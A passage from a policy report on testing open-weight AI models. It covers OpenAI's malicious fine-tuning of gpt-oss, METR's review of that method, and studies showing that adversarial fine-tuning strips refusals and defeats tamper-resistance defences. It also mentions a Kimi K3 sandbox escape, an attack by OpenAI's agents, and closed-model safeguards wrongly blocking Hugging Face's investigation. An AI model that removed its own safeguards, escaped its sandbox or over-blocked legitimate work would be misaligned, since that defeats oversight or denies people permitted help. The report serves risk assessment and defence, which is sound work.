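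The public may no longer see such warnings. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If CAISI's test results stay private, an American company choosing between open-weight models will have to rely on the developers' own figures, which in DeepSeek's case were too favourable.

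### Alternatives to the exemption

The simplest alternative is to put open-weight models through the same review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open-weight and closed models. A voluntary version would need only a change to the framework, and an American open-weight developer could take part by sharing its model before publishing it, just as a closed developer does. The burden on small firms should be modest, because the government runs the benchmark and few of their models would be capable enough to qualify for review.

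MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail, enforcing the ban through platforms that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that run them. AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* also calls enforcement futile and recommends preparing for a world where anyone can download powerful models.

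A model's size can make a ban somewhat more practical than Peng suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users would have to rent servers, and American cloud companies could refuse to run a banned model. A foreign government or a criminal group with servers abroad could still use it, so a ban would be least effective against the most capable attackers. To address this, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers, and he would make access to the American market depend on passing the review.

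Export controls would apply earlier, to the chips that developers need for training. They require no cooperation from the model's developer, but they slow harmless models too and are hard to enforce. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of distilling American models. Moonshot has not responded to either allegation. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the government to consider restricting open releases that rely on unauthorised distillation. Such a restriction would protect the companies' intellectual property, but it would not cover dangerous models developed without distillation.

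The congressional report that Uren describes supports chip controls and action against distillation, and recommends building up American open-weight models. Uren prefers the last of these because companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative. It would also give customers models whose developers are subject to American law. But if the policy succeeds, American open-weight models will move closer to the frontier, and a testing programme that still exempts them will leave untested the models that the government helped make more capable.

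## How OpenAI changed its tests before releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. An individual with modest equipment can run them, unlike the largest Chinese models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the company needed to run more safety tests before releasing them, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

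Probably no law required those tests. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training, so the total was no more than about

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations.

That is below the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models and about a thirteenth of the threshold in the American state laws, which were not yet in force. OpenAI ran the tests under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. A company that released a similar model today without testing altered versions would probably break none of these laws.

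### Why testing the shipped model was not enough

Developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading when people can download and modify its weights. Gryphon Free Response, one of OpenAI's tests, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but it scored higher than the experts after OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further. The zero mainly measures how the model behaves for people who don't modify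 it.

OpenAI tested the default model and found it below the company's indicative thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI did not fine-tune a version for self-improvement, because the model was far from High and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

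### Building the attacker's version

Wallace and colleagues call their method "malicious fine-tuning". The developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible in a chosen field, then measures the result. An attacker might want to remove a model's refusals or add to its knowledge, and this tampering test covers both.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on a finished one. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its in-house training methods, which few real attackers could match.

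The first altered version refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then made a biology version, trained on specialist material and on using a web browser, and a cybersecurity version, trained on puzzles from hacking competitions. It kept all of these versions private.

The company compared these versions with OpenAI o3, a closed model that it had already judged below High. For biology, it used a copy of o3 that did not refuse requests, because it assumed that attackers can often get past a closed model's refusals by prompting. It also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

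OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with three competitors that it had not fine-tuned. This probably understates what an attacker could get from the competitors and overstates how much gpt-oss added. A near-tie is therefore fairly good evidence that gpt-oss added little.

### What the tests found in 2025

The expert scores in the table come from the paper and the model card, and they are of different kinds. For example, the tacit knowledge figure is the experts' most common answer, while the TroubleshootingBench figure is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

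| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on what specialists learn by doing | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
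| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Not given for all four | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | Lower, by 3 points in the model card | Not compared |
| Five simulated computer networks, without hints | None | Both 0% | Not compared |

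In biology, the altered model was close to o3. OpenAI's paper and model card rank the two differently on tacit knowledge, with o3 ahead in the model card. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the paper and the released version for the card, so small differences between their results mean little. The altered model fell short most clearly in debugging laboratory procedures, where it stayed below the experts even after OpenAI added training data for that skill.

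Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cyber tests, and the fine-tuned version did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. On the professional puzzles, the gain from training was within the margin of error.

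An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws on their own machine, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's live network.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two scored about the same in biology, so the halving gave little protection. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more reassuring reading, that an attacker might not gain much by putting the biology data back.

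### Two standards in one decision

OpenAI applied an absolute standard and a marginal one. The absolute standard is the High threshold, whose 2021 baseline does not change when a competitor releases a model. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion, because if o3 is below High, an altered model that is no better than o3 must be below it too.

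The marginal standard measures what the release adds to the open models people can already download. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not intervene after releasing the weights. This makes some sense, since an attacker will choose the best open model available. But the inability to intervene is at least as good a reason to insist on the absolute standard, because a mistake about the threshold would be permanent.

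Both standards favoured release in August 2025, though the marginal one might not have done so a few weeks earlier. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open competitor, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than an unaltered copy of R1-0528. Partway through the assessment, two Chinese companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added both models to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so the marginal standard gave no result there.

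If OpenAI had finished its tests before those two models appeared, its model would have been below High but noticeably better at biology than any open competitor. The absolute standard would have permitted the release, but the marginal standard would have counted against it. The standards would also conflict if a competitor had already published a model above High. Releasing a second one would add little, so the marginal standard would permit it even though the absolute standard would not. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels this way without any single large step. Neither the paper nor the model card gives a rule for choosing between the standards when they conflict.

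Under a sensible rule, a developer could use the marginal standard to justify more caution with a model below the threshold, but never to justify releasing one above it. The developer would then sometimes withhold a model that gives attackers nothing new, while its competitors kept the market. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues have moved towards the marginal standard in summarising their own results. In 2025 they wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release. In the conference version of their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), they write that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" is limited.

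### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. According to METR's later account of its part, OpenAI asked for additional tests or ways to draw out more of the model's dangerous capabilities. The suggestions had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR assessed only the method, not the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

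METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests. The results and transcripts came from an altered o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments later, partly in response to the reviewers' advice. METR also met with the researchers, in what the model card describes as a one-hour question-and-answer session.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it implemented eight, including five of the urgent ones, though METR reports OpenAI's figure as nine. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and says it acted on 11.

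Some of the changes made the test harder to pass. METR pressed for more work on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert score. If the altered gpt-oss had passed it, the case for staying below High would have been much weaker. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added the training data on faulty procedures. The altered model still fell short, and the review makes that result more convincing.

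One reviewer recommended that OpenAI apply stronger scaffolds across all its tests, but OpenAI did not do so because it had partly tried them and expected little extra gain.

In its sixth urgent recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for High, and it considers this only partially addressed. OpenAI said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered model mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High. METR asked only for clear criteria and did not judge whether the criteria were right.

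METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account. METR reports that it changed no conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed one passage comparing how the published paper and an earlier draft handled these criteria.

The review was therefore much more useful for improving the experiment than as assurance about the release. METR did not check whether OpenAI had followed its policy, so the review was not an audit.

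### Attackers and tools the tests did not cover

Wallace described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the model card describes the hacking results as probable lower bounds, because better scaffolds or training could raise them. The results are best read as an estimate of what a strong attacker could have achieved with mid-2025 methods.

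The assumed budget was large compared with the cost of training the model. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price chosen here for illustration, the original training run would have cost about $4.2 million. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could spend a third of that, about $1.4 million, and so become a provider under the European Commission's one-third test. Money probably limited the simulated attack less than the small training sets and simple tools that Wallace and colleagues point to. The training sets included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws.

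Someone with more resources could go further. METR gives an example that OpenAI's assumptions left out, in which a biology start-up retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up need not intend any harm. This matters because the High threshold concerns novices, who do not need to know how to fine-tune a model if someone else has already uploaded a more capable version.

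Developers also describe their imagined attackers in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI described its attacker's skill, data and money fairly explicitly but did not specify how long the attacker could keep working.

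People who downloaded the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 can connect them to any scaffold built since. A better scaffold might partly correct the model's poor time management and tendency to give up early, by keeping track of progress or dividing the work among several copies of the model. OpenAI can retest gpt-oss when such tools appear, but a bad result would come too late to stop anyone using it.

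### What has happened since

OpenAI did not repeat the procedure for its next open-weight release, two content-classification models fine-tuned from gpt-oss and published in October 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that their training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case work "cross applies". This was reasonable, because anyone wanting a dangerous model could already start from gpt-oss itself. OpenAI's approach resembles the EU Code's lighter route for models similar to one already assessed, and it works only while the derived model stays close to the original. OpenAI lists no open-weight model among its releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, so that period provides no newer OpenAI case to compare.

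Meta, by contrast, left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, an open-weight coding model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But one expert can alter the model and share it with everyone else. Meta's card for a later open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks under preparedness.

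Outside researchers can run this kind of test without the developer. Black, Hanke and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning to check the safeguards of a model trained on genetic sequences (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). Tse and colleagues now say that worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before an open-weight release. Their list of changes to test for is longer than OpenAI's and includes merging and compressing models.

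The 2025 comparison with open models is out of date, and a model like gpt-oss would now add very little to what attackers can download. DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2-Speciale scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks in December 2025, according to DeepSeek's own figures, which Zhang cites. CAISI later rated DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which came out in the same month as gpt-oss. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once. A year earlier, neither o3 nor the altered gpt-oss had solved any of OpenAI's much smaller networks unaided. The networks differed, so the results do not measure progress exactly, and the testers of Kimi K3 had not fine-tuned it to be more dangerous.

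The comparison with closed models has changed even more. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its closed model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. In 2025 OpenAI could argue that an open model weaker than its closed reference model, o3, was safe enough to release because o3 was below High. A developer that used Astra as the reference could not make that argument, since a model can be much weaker than Astra and still be above the High threshold. The developer would have to keep an old model such as o3 as its reference, or publish the threshold and measure its open model against that.

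## How open-weight models are tested, and what tampering studies find

OpenAI's decision to test an altered copy of gpt-oss before releasing it was unusual. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Their review, for the non-profit research institution RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. It proposes a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4. Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none. (EU law's principle of proportionality, which Mougan and colleagues apply to AI testing, is a different idea.)

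The count treats every family alike, so a model too weak to be worth misusing counts as much as one near the frontier. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models do not mention tampering tests. When the paper came out in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only such model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. That test alone would not show that gpt-oss meets all four of RAND's criteria. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

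*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three leading developers had published about safety testing by July 2025. Meta said it had assessed the weapons risks of its Llama models but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 covered requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. The developers may have run tests that they kept private, but customers and regulators cannot rely on unreported tests.

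### Why testing the released version is not enough

Most safety tests send a model prompts and score its answers. Tse and colleagues point out that these tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because an attacker with the weights can also change the model. They say tampering tests give a tighter upper bound. As with gpt-oss, though, an attacker with better methods could still exceed the result.

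Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can miss how unsafe it becomes once someone removes its safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests of the kind a terrorist might make, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Released open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, but versions stripped of their safeguards failed every time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 once altered.

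The score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

### How the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the AI safety research group FAR.AI, measured the difference between released and altered models at several sizes. They used five Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Publishing a set of real weapons questions with correct answers would have been dangerous, so they estimated what they call "effective dangerous capability" from two safer measurements:

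effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects the model answers correctly. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The "safety gap" is the altered model's effective dangerous capability minus the released model's.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% for the released models and reached up to 95% for the altered ones. If compliance rose from 5% to 95%, a model with 55% accuracy would have a gap of

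0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.50,

while a model with 85% accuracy would have a gap of

0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.77.

Most of the released models look equally safe whatever their size because they refuse nearly everything. Among the altered versions, more capable models are more dangerous. A developer that tests only the released version would miss this increase and would underestimate the danger most for its largest model.

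The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that answered every question at random would score about 0.25. The questions are also harmless, so the measure will overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous ones. The study covers only two model families, whose developers had not designed the safeguards to survive tampering.

Both families date from 2024, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

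### Whether any safeguard survives

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, but they tested them with their own choice of attacks and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a common test and used it to subject 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering. Some imitate an attacker, and others imitate a firm that accidentally weakens the safeguards while fine-tuning on harmless data.

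In one tampering study, researchers scored models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. At least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models. These included five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some altered models looked very harmful but had lost so much ability that they might have been useless to an attacker. Even with the limit, a convincing answer can be wrong. The results show that tampering removes refusals, but not that an 8-billion-parameter model could help someone build a weapon.

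Casper and colleagues found that defences look much stronger in the papers that propose them than in independent tests. Those papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. In tests by other researchers, the best defences withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many leading methods failed within dozens.

The difference may be smaller than it appears, because examples and steps are different units. A step is one update to the weights and usually uses several examples. If each step used 32 examples, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples, which is within the range that some proposers claim. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the difference look larger. However, they note that researchers have already overturned some conclusions about tamper resistance because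 the testing was unreliable, so the units cannot explain the whole difference.

A more basic reason is that people who propose a defence tend to train and test it against a narrow set of attacks, and a defence that stops one kind of tampering can fail against another. For example, Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods, which try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, hide that knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. If a rule gave credit for tamper resistance, someone other than the developer would need to choose the attacks.

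### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find that material and teach it to the model. If the developer relies on refusal training instead, an attacker who removes the refusals gets access to everything the model knows.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted adversarial fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. One of these studies, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), filtered out material related to biological threats. In a later paper, Casper and colleagues report that this filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and that the model withstood thousands of steps of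 fine-tuning. Kyle O'Brien also co-wrote the later paper, but it cites other groups that reduced biological knowledge by filtering.

At the same ratio, the computing for a filter on a larger model such as gpt-oss-120b would cost less than $42,000, based on the earlier estimate of $4.2 million for training. The bigger financial risk is that the filter fails, which a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run. The developer might then have to train the model again from the start.

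Filtering also has several limits:

- A filtered model can use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' model could still answer questions about biological threats when they supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.
- It seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics. Casper and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues from 2025 in which filtering a more specialised scientific topic did not produce a durable safeguard.
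- It may not suit hacking, because the knowledge that attackers need overlaps with what defenders need.
- It can remove useful material. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents.

Wallace and colleagues found that limiting the biology data in gpt-oss also brought little benefit, and Casper and colleagues conclude that the outcome may depend on how a developer filters the data. Outsiders have trouble checking this because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used for filtering. Both figures would be easy to report, and a transparency rule could reasonably require them.

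The first limit matters most for agents, which often have a web browser. Human experts are better than novices at searching the web for specialist answers, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Some unlearning methods stopped the filtered model from using dangerous documents, but only until someone tampered with it.

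Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can filter its pretraining data. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's weights inherits whatever the original developer left in. A better filter developed later won't help with a model that is already public.

### Who pays, and whether a small developer can

Little has been published on what tampering tests cost. None of the three American state laws requires them, and the EU's Code calls for them only for systemic-risk models, so for most models, whoever chooses to run the tests pays for them, often a university or non-profit. FAR.AI, for example, helped build the Safety Gap Toolkit and TamperBench, which are free for anyone to use. Companies sometimes fund other kinds of outside testing. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the start-up Gray Swan funds its own public tracker, which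 compares how models behave as agents.

A small developer could probably afford a basic tampering test. TamperBench tried 40 settings for each of nine kinds of tampering, or 360 runs per model. If each run took an hour on one chip, at $2 per hour, they would cost $720 in total. But the developer's model would probably fail, since none of the 21 models TamperBench tested passed. A buyer or regulator would learn more from testing what the model can do once its refusals are gone, but this is harder to measure. OpenAI needed specialist training data, unpublished test questions and expert scores for comparison. The free toolkits offer rougher substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions.

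Cost also rises with model size. On a machine with eight H100 chips, the Safety Gap Toolkit can remove the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate code for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about nine times the toolkit's limit. Its weights would take up 5.6 terabytes in the toolkit's usual format of two bytes per parameter, while eight 80-gigabyte chips hold 0.64 terabytes. A small firm could rent enough machines for a few days but might not have engineers who could make them work together.

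Under the EU's approach, the original developer tests for such changes. If developers also published the results, small firms would avoid this expense, and only firms that added hazardous data or a lot of extra training would need to run their own tests. Few original developers currently publish results that others could rely on.

### Checking thousands of modified versions

People are altering models much faster than anyone tests them. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that one free tool had, by its creator's count, produced more than 3,500 versions without safeguards, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Journalists used it to alter Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. By autumn 2026, according to CBS News, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories whose models were advertised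 as uncensored or free of safeguards. Some of these are probably copies of one another.

Running TamperBench's full set of attacks on 3,500 models would take 1.26 million runs. Most of those runs would be unnecessary, because when an uploader advertises that a model's safeguards are gone, a few dozen prompts would confirm it. It is more useful to check whether the modified model can do anything dangerous that its parent model could not do with its refusals removed. If the uploader only removed refusals, a worst-case test of the parent already covers the modified model.

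A platform can use the parent's result only if it knows which model the parent was. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models came from separate training runs. With these, Hugging Face could reserve expensive tests for versions with no known parent or with large changes to the weights. But a platform can't tell from a model's ancestry what data someone added, and a small change can matter. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model, are another option. Users can switch off watermarks that a model adds as it generates text. Watermarks within the weights are harder to remove, but it is also harder to make them both robust and unnoticeable.

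Casper and colleagues list testing at this scale as one of 16 unsolved problems. Hugging Face and similar platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules, and running tampering tests would add to that work.

### What researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues see the most basic open question as whether tamper resistance can ever be a serious barrier. Even if a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right training data might be harder for attackers than the computing, but it is unclear how much it would slow them down. If tamper resistance adds only a few dollars to the cost of an attack, a law requiring it would give the public little protection.

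Researchers also don't know which attacks a good test has to include. Most studies use fine-tuning. Merging two models, compressing a model or training a smaller one to imitate it can also weaken safeguards, but researchers have not yet tested these methods on defences built to resist tampering. Trying every combination would cost too much, and nobody has worked out which ones a tester could safely skip, so two developers could both report a tampering test after doing very different amounts of testing.

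Developers might learn more before release if they could let people use a model without giving them all of its weights. They could keep part of the model on their own server and let users run the rest, but this slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part. They could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs they have encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but even the smaller gpt-oss model has about 20 billion.

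### Outside scrutiny

Supporters of open release reply that it lets many more people look for flaws. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the letter accepts that the risks are real but argues that open models increase transparency, help defenders and allow people to find and fix vulnerabilities. In one example from that month, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attempted attack and blocked it.

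Tampering research supports the point about transparency. Dombrowski, Hossain and their colleagues could measure how safeguards fail only because Meta, Alibaba and others had published their weights. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, adds that testers can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, so others can repeat their tests on the same version. A company that hosts a closed model can change it between tests.

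The claim that people can fix the flaws they find is weaker, because a fix does not reach downloaded copies unless users install it. Outside researchers also choose which models to study, so a capable model from a lesser-known developer may attract no papers while a popular Llama model attracts dozens.

Open release therefore can't replace testing before publication, though the developer doesn't have to test alone. It could give a few outside testers the weights some weeks early and let them fine-tune the model. The testers would have the same access as a future attacker, while the developer could still decide not to publish. METR did not have this access when it reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss.

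## Adapting a closed-model risk framework: Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues that makes early outside testing part of a plan for an open-weight model's whole life cycle. Concordia AI is a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI is a Chinese company with roots in Tsinghua University that develops the GLM models. Their framework is probably the most explicit attempt so far to adapt a closed-model framework to open weights.

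Tse and colleagues started from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published in July 2026. Many of its protocols depend on the developer being able to restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. They identified these protocols and proposed replacements. Their version covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. This excludes most small developers' models, but a small firm's version of a leading open model might be covered.

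### The six stages

| Stage | What the original protocol relies on | Why it breaks | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying risks | A developer that can see how people use the model | The developer loses sight of use, and users can remove safeguards and the labels that mark AI-generated content | Add the risks from altered copies, including flaws that spread to every product built on the model |
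| 2. Setting thresholds | Safeguards and restricted access that absorb some of the risk | Most of these disappear when the weights are public | Keep the same unacceptable outcomes, but treat a less capable model as having reached the threshold |
| 3. Analysing risks | Tests of the system as customers will use it, then usage monitoring | Users can alter the model and run it privately | Test altered versions, give auditors full access and watch for indirect signs of misuse |
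| 4. Evaluating risks | Controlled deployment for models of intermediate risk | The controls end when the developer publishes the weights | Use staged, gated or hosted access while deciding whether to publish |
| 5. Reducing risks | Customer identity checks, filters and oversight of deployments | The developer no longer stands between the user and the model | Filter the training data, build safeguards into the weights and involve the platforms that distribute them |
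| 6. Governance | The developer's risk committees and review boards | They have no authority over people who modify or host the model | Add similar processes at modifiers, hosts and platforms, and publish enough for outsiders to check |

Of these replacements, testing altered versions suits open weights well, for the reasons described in tampering research, but indirect monitoring is much weaker. One of its methods is to infer how people misuse downloaded models from abuse of similar hosted ones. But people whose plans would get them banned from a hosted service have the most reason to use a downloaded model, so the two kinds of abuse may look quite different. Tse and colleagues accept that these methods do not restore the developer's view of how people use the model.

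Some of the proposed safeguards are also far from ready. Researchers have shown only in small models that selected capabilities can be confined to separate modules during pretraining, which would let a developer leave a dangerous module out of the published weights. Guard models, which screen prompts and answers, are available now. They will not stop a determined attacker, but they can help a start-up that wants to deploy an open model responsibly and cannot afford to build its own filters.

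### Why the same capability counts for more

The original framework has two kinds of threshold. "Red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that a developer needs stronger protections. Tse and colleagues keep both and use four dimensions to decide how large a safety margin an open-weight model needs:

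- **Deployment environment** is where and how people run the model. A host can impose the same settings on everyone, but a downloaded model may end up in a bank, a hospital or a private project with no oversight.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do to make the harm possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model by fine-tuning it.
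- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through fast software updates or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of running a separate test for each dimension.

Tse and colleagues argue for a lower threshold because the same measured capability creates more risk when the weights are public. The host of a closed model can refuse some customers, limit how others use the model and ban those who abuse it, so part of the model's capability never reaches attackers, whereas an open release reaches everyone at once. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one server, professional teams and actors with resources like the developer's. Even ordinary users add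 to the risk, since they can download versions that the other groups have altered.

The conclusion seems right, but applying it is harder than it looks. Suppose a developer scores a model from 0 to 100 on how much it helps with cyberattacks. The framework gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. For a closed release, a model that scores below 50 is in the green zone. From 50 it is in the yellow zone, where risk is tolerable only with extra protections, and from 80 it is in the red zone, where risk is unacceptable. The model scores 45 with its refusals working and 60 after testers fine-tune it for hacking.

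| Release and method | Score | Yellow starts at | Red starts at | Zone |
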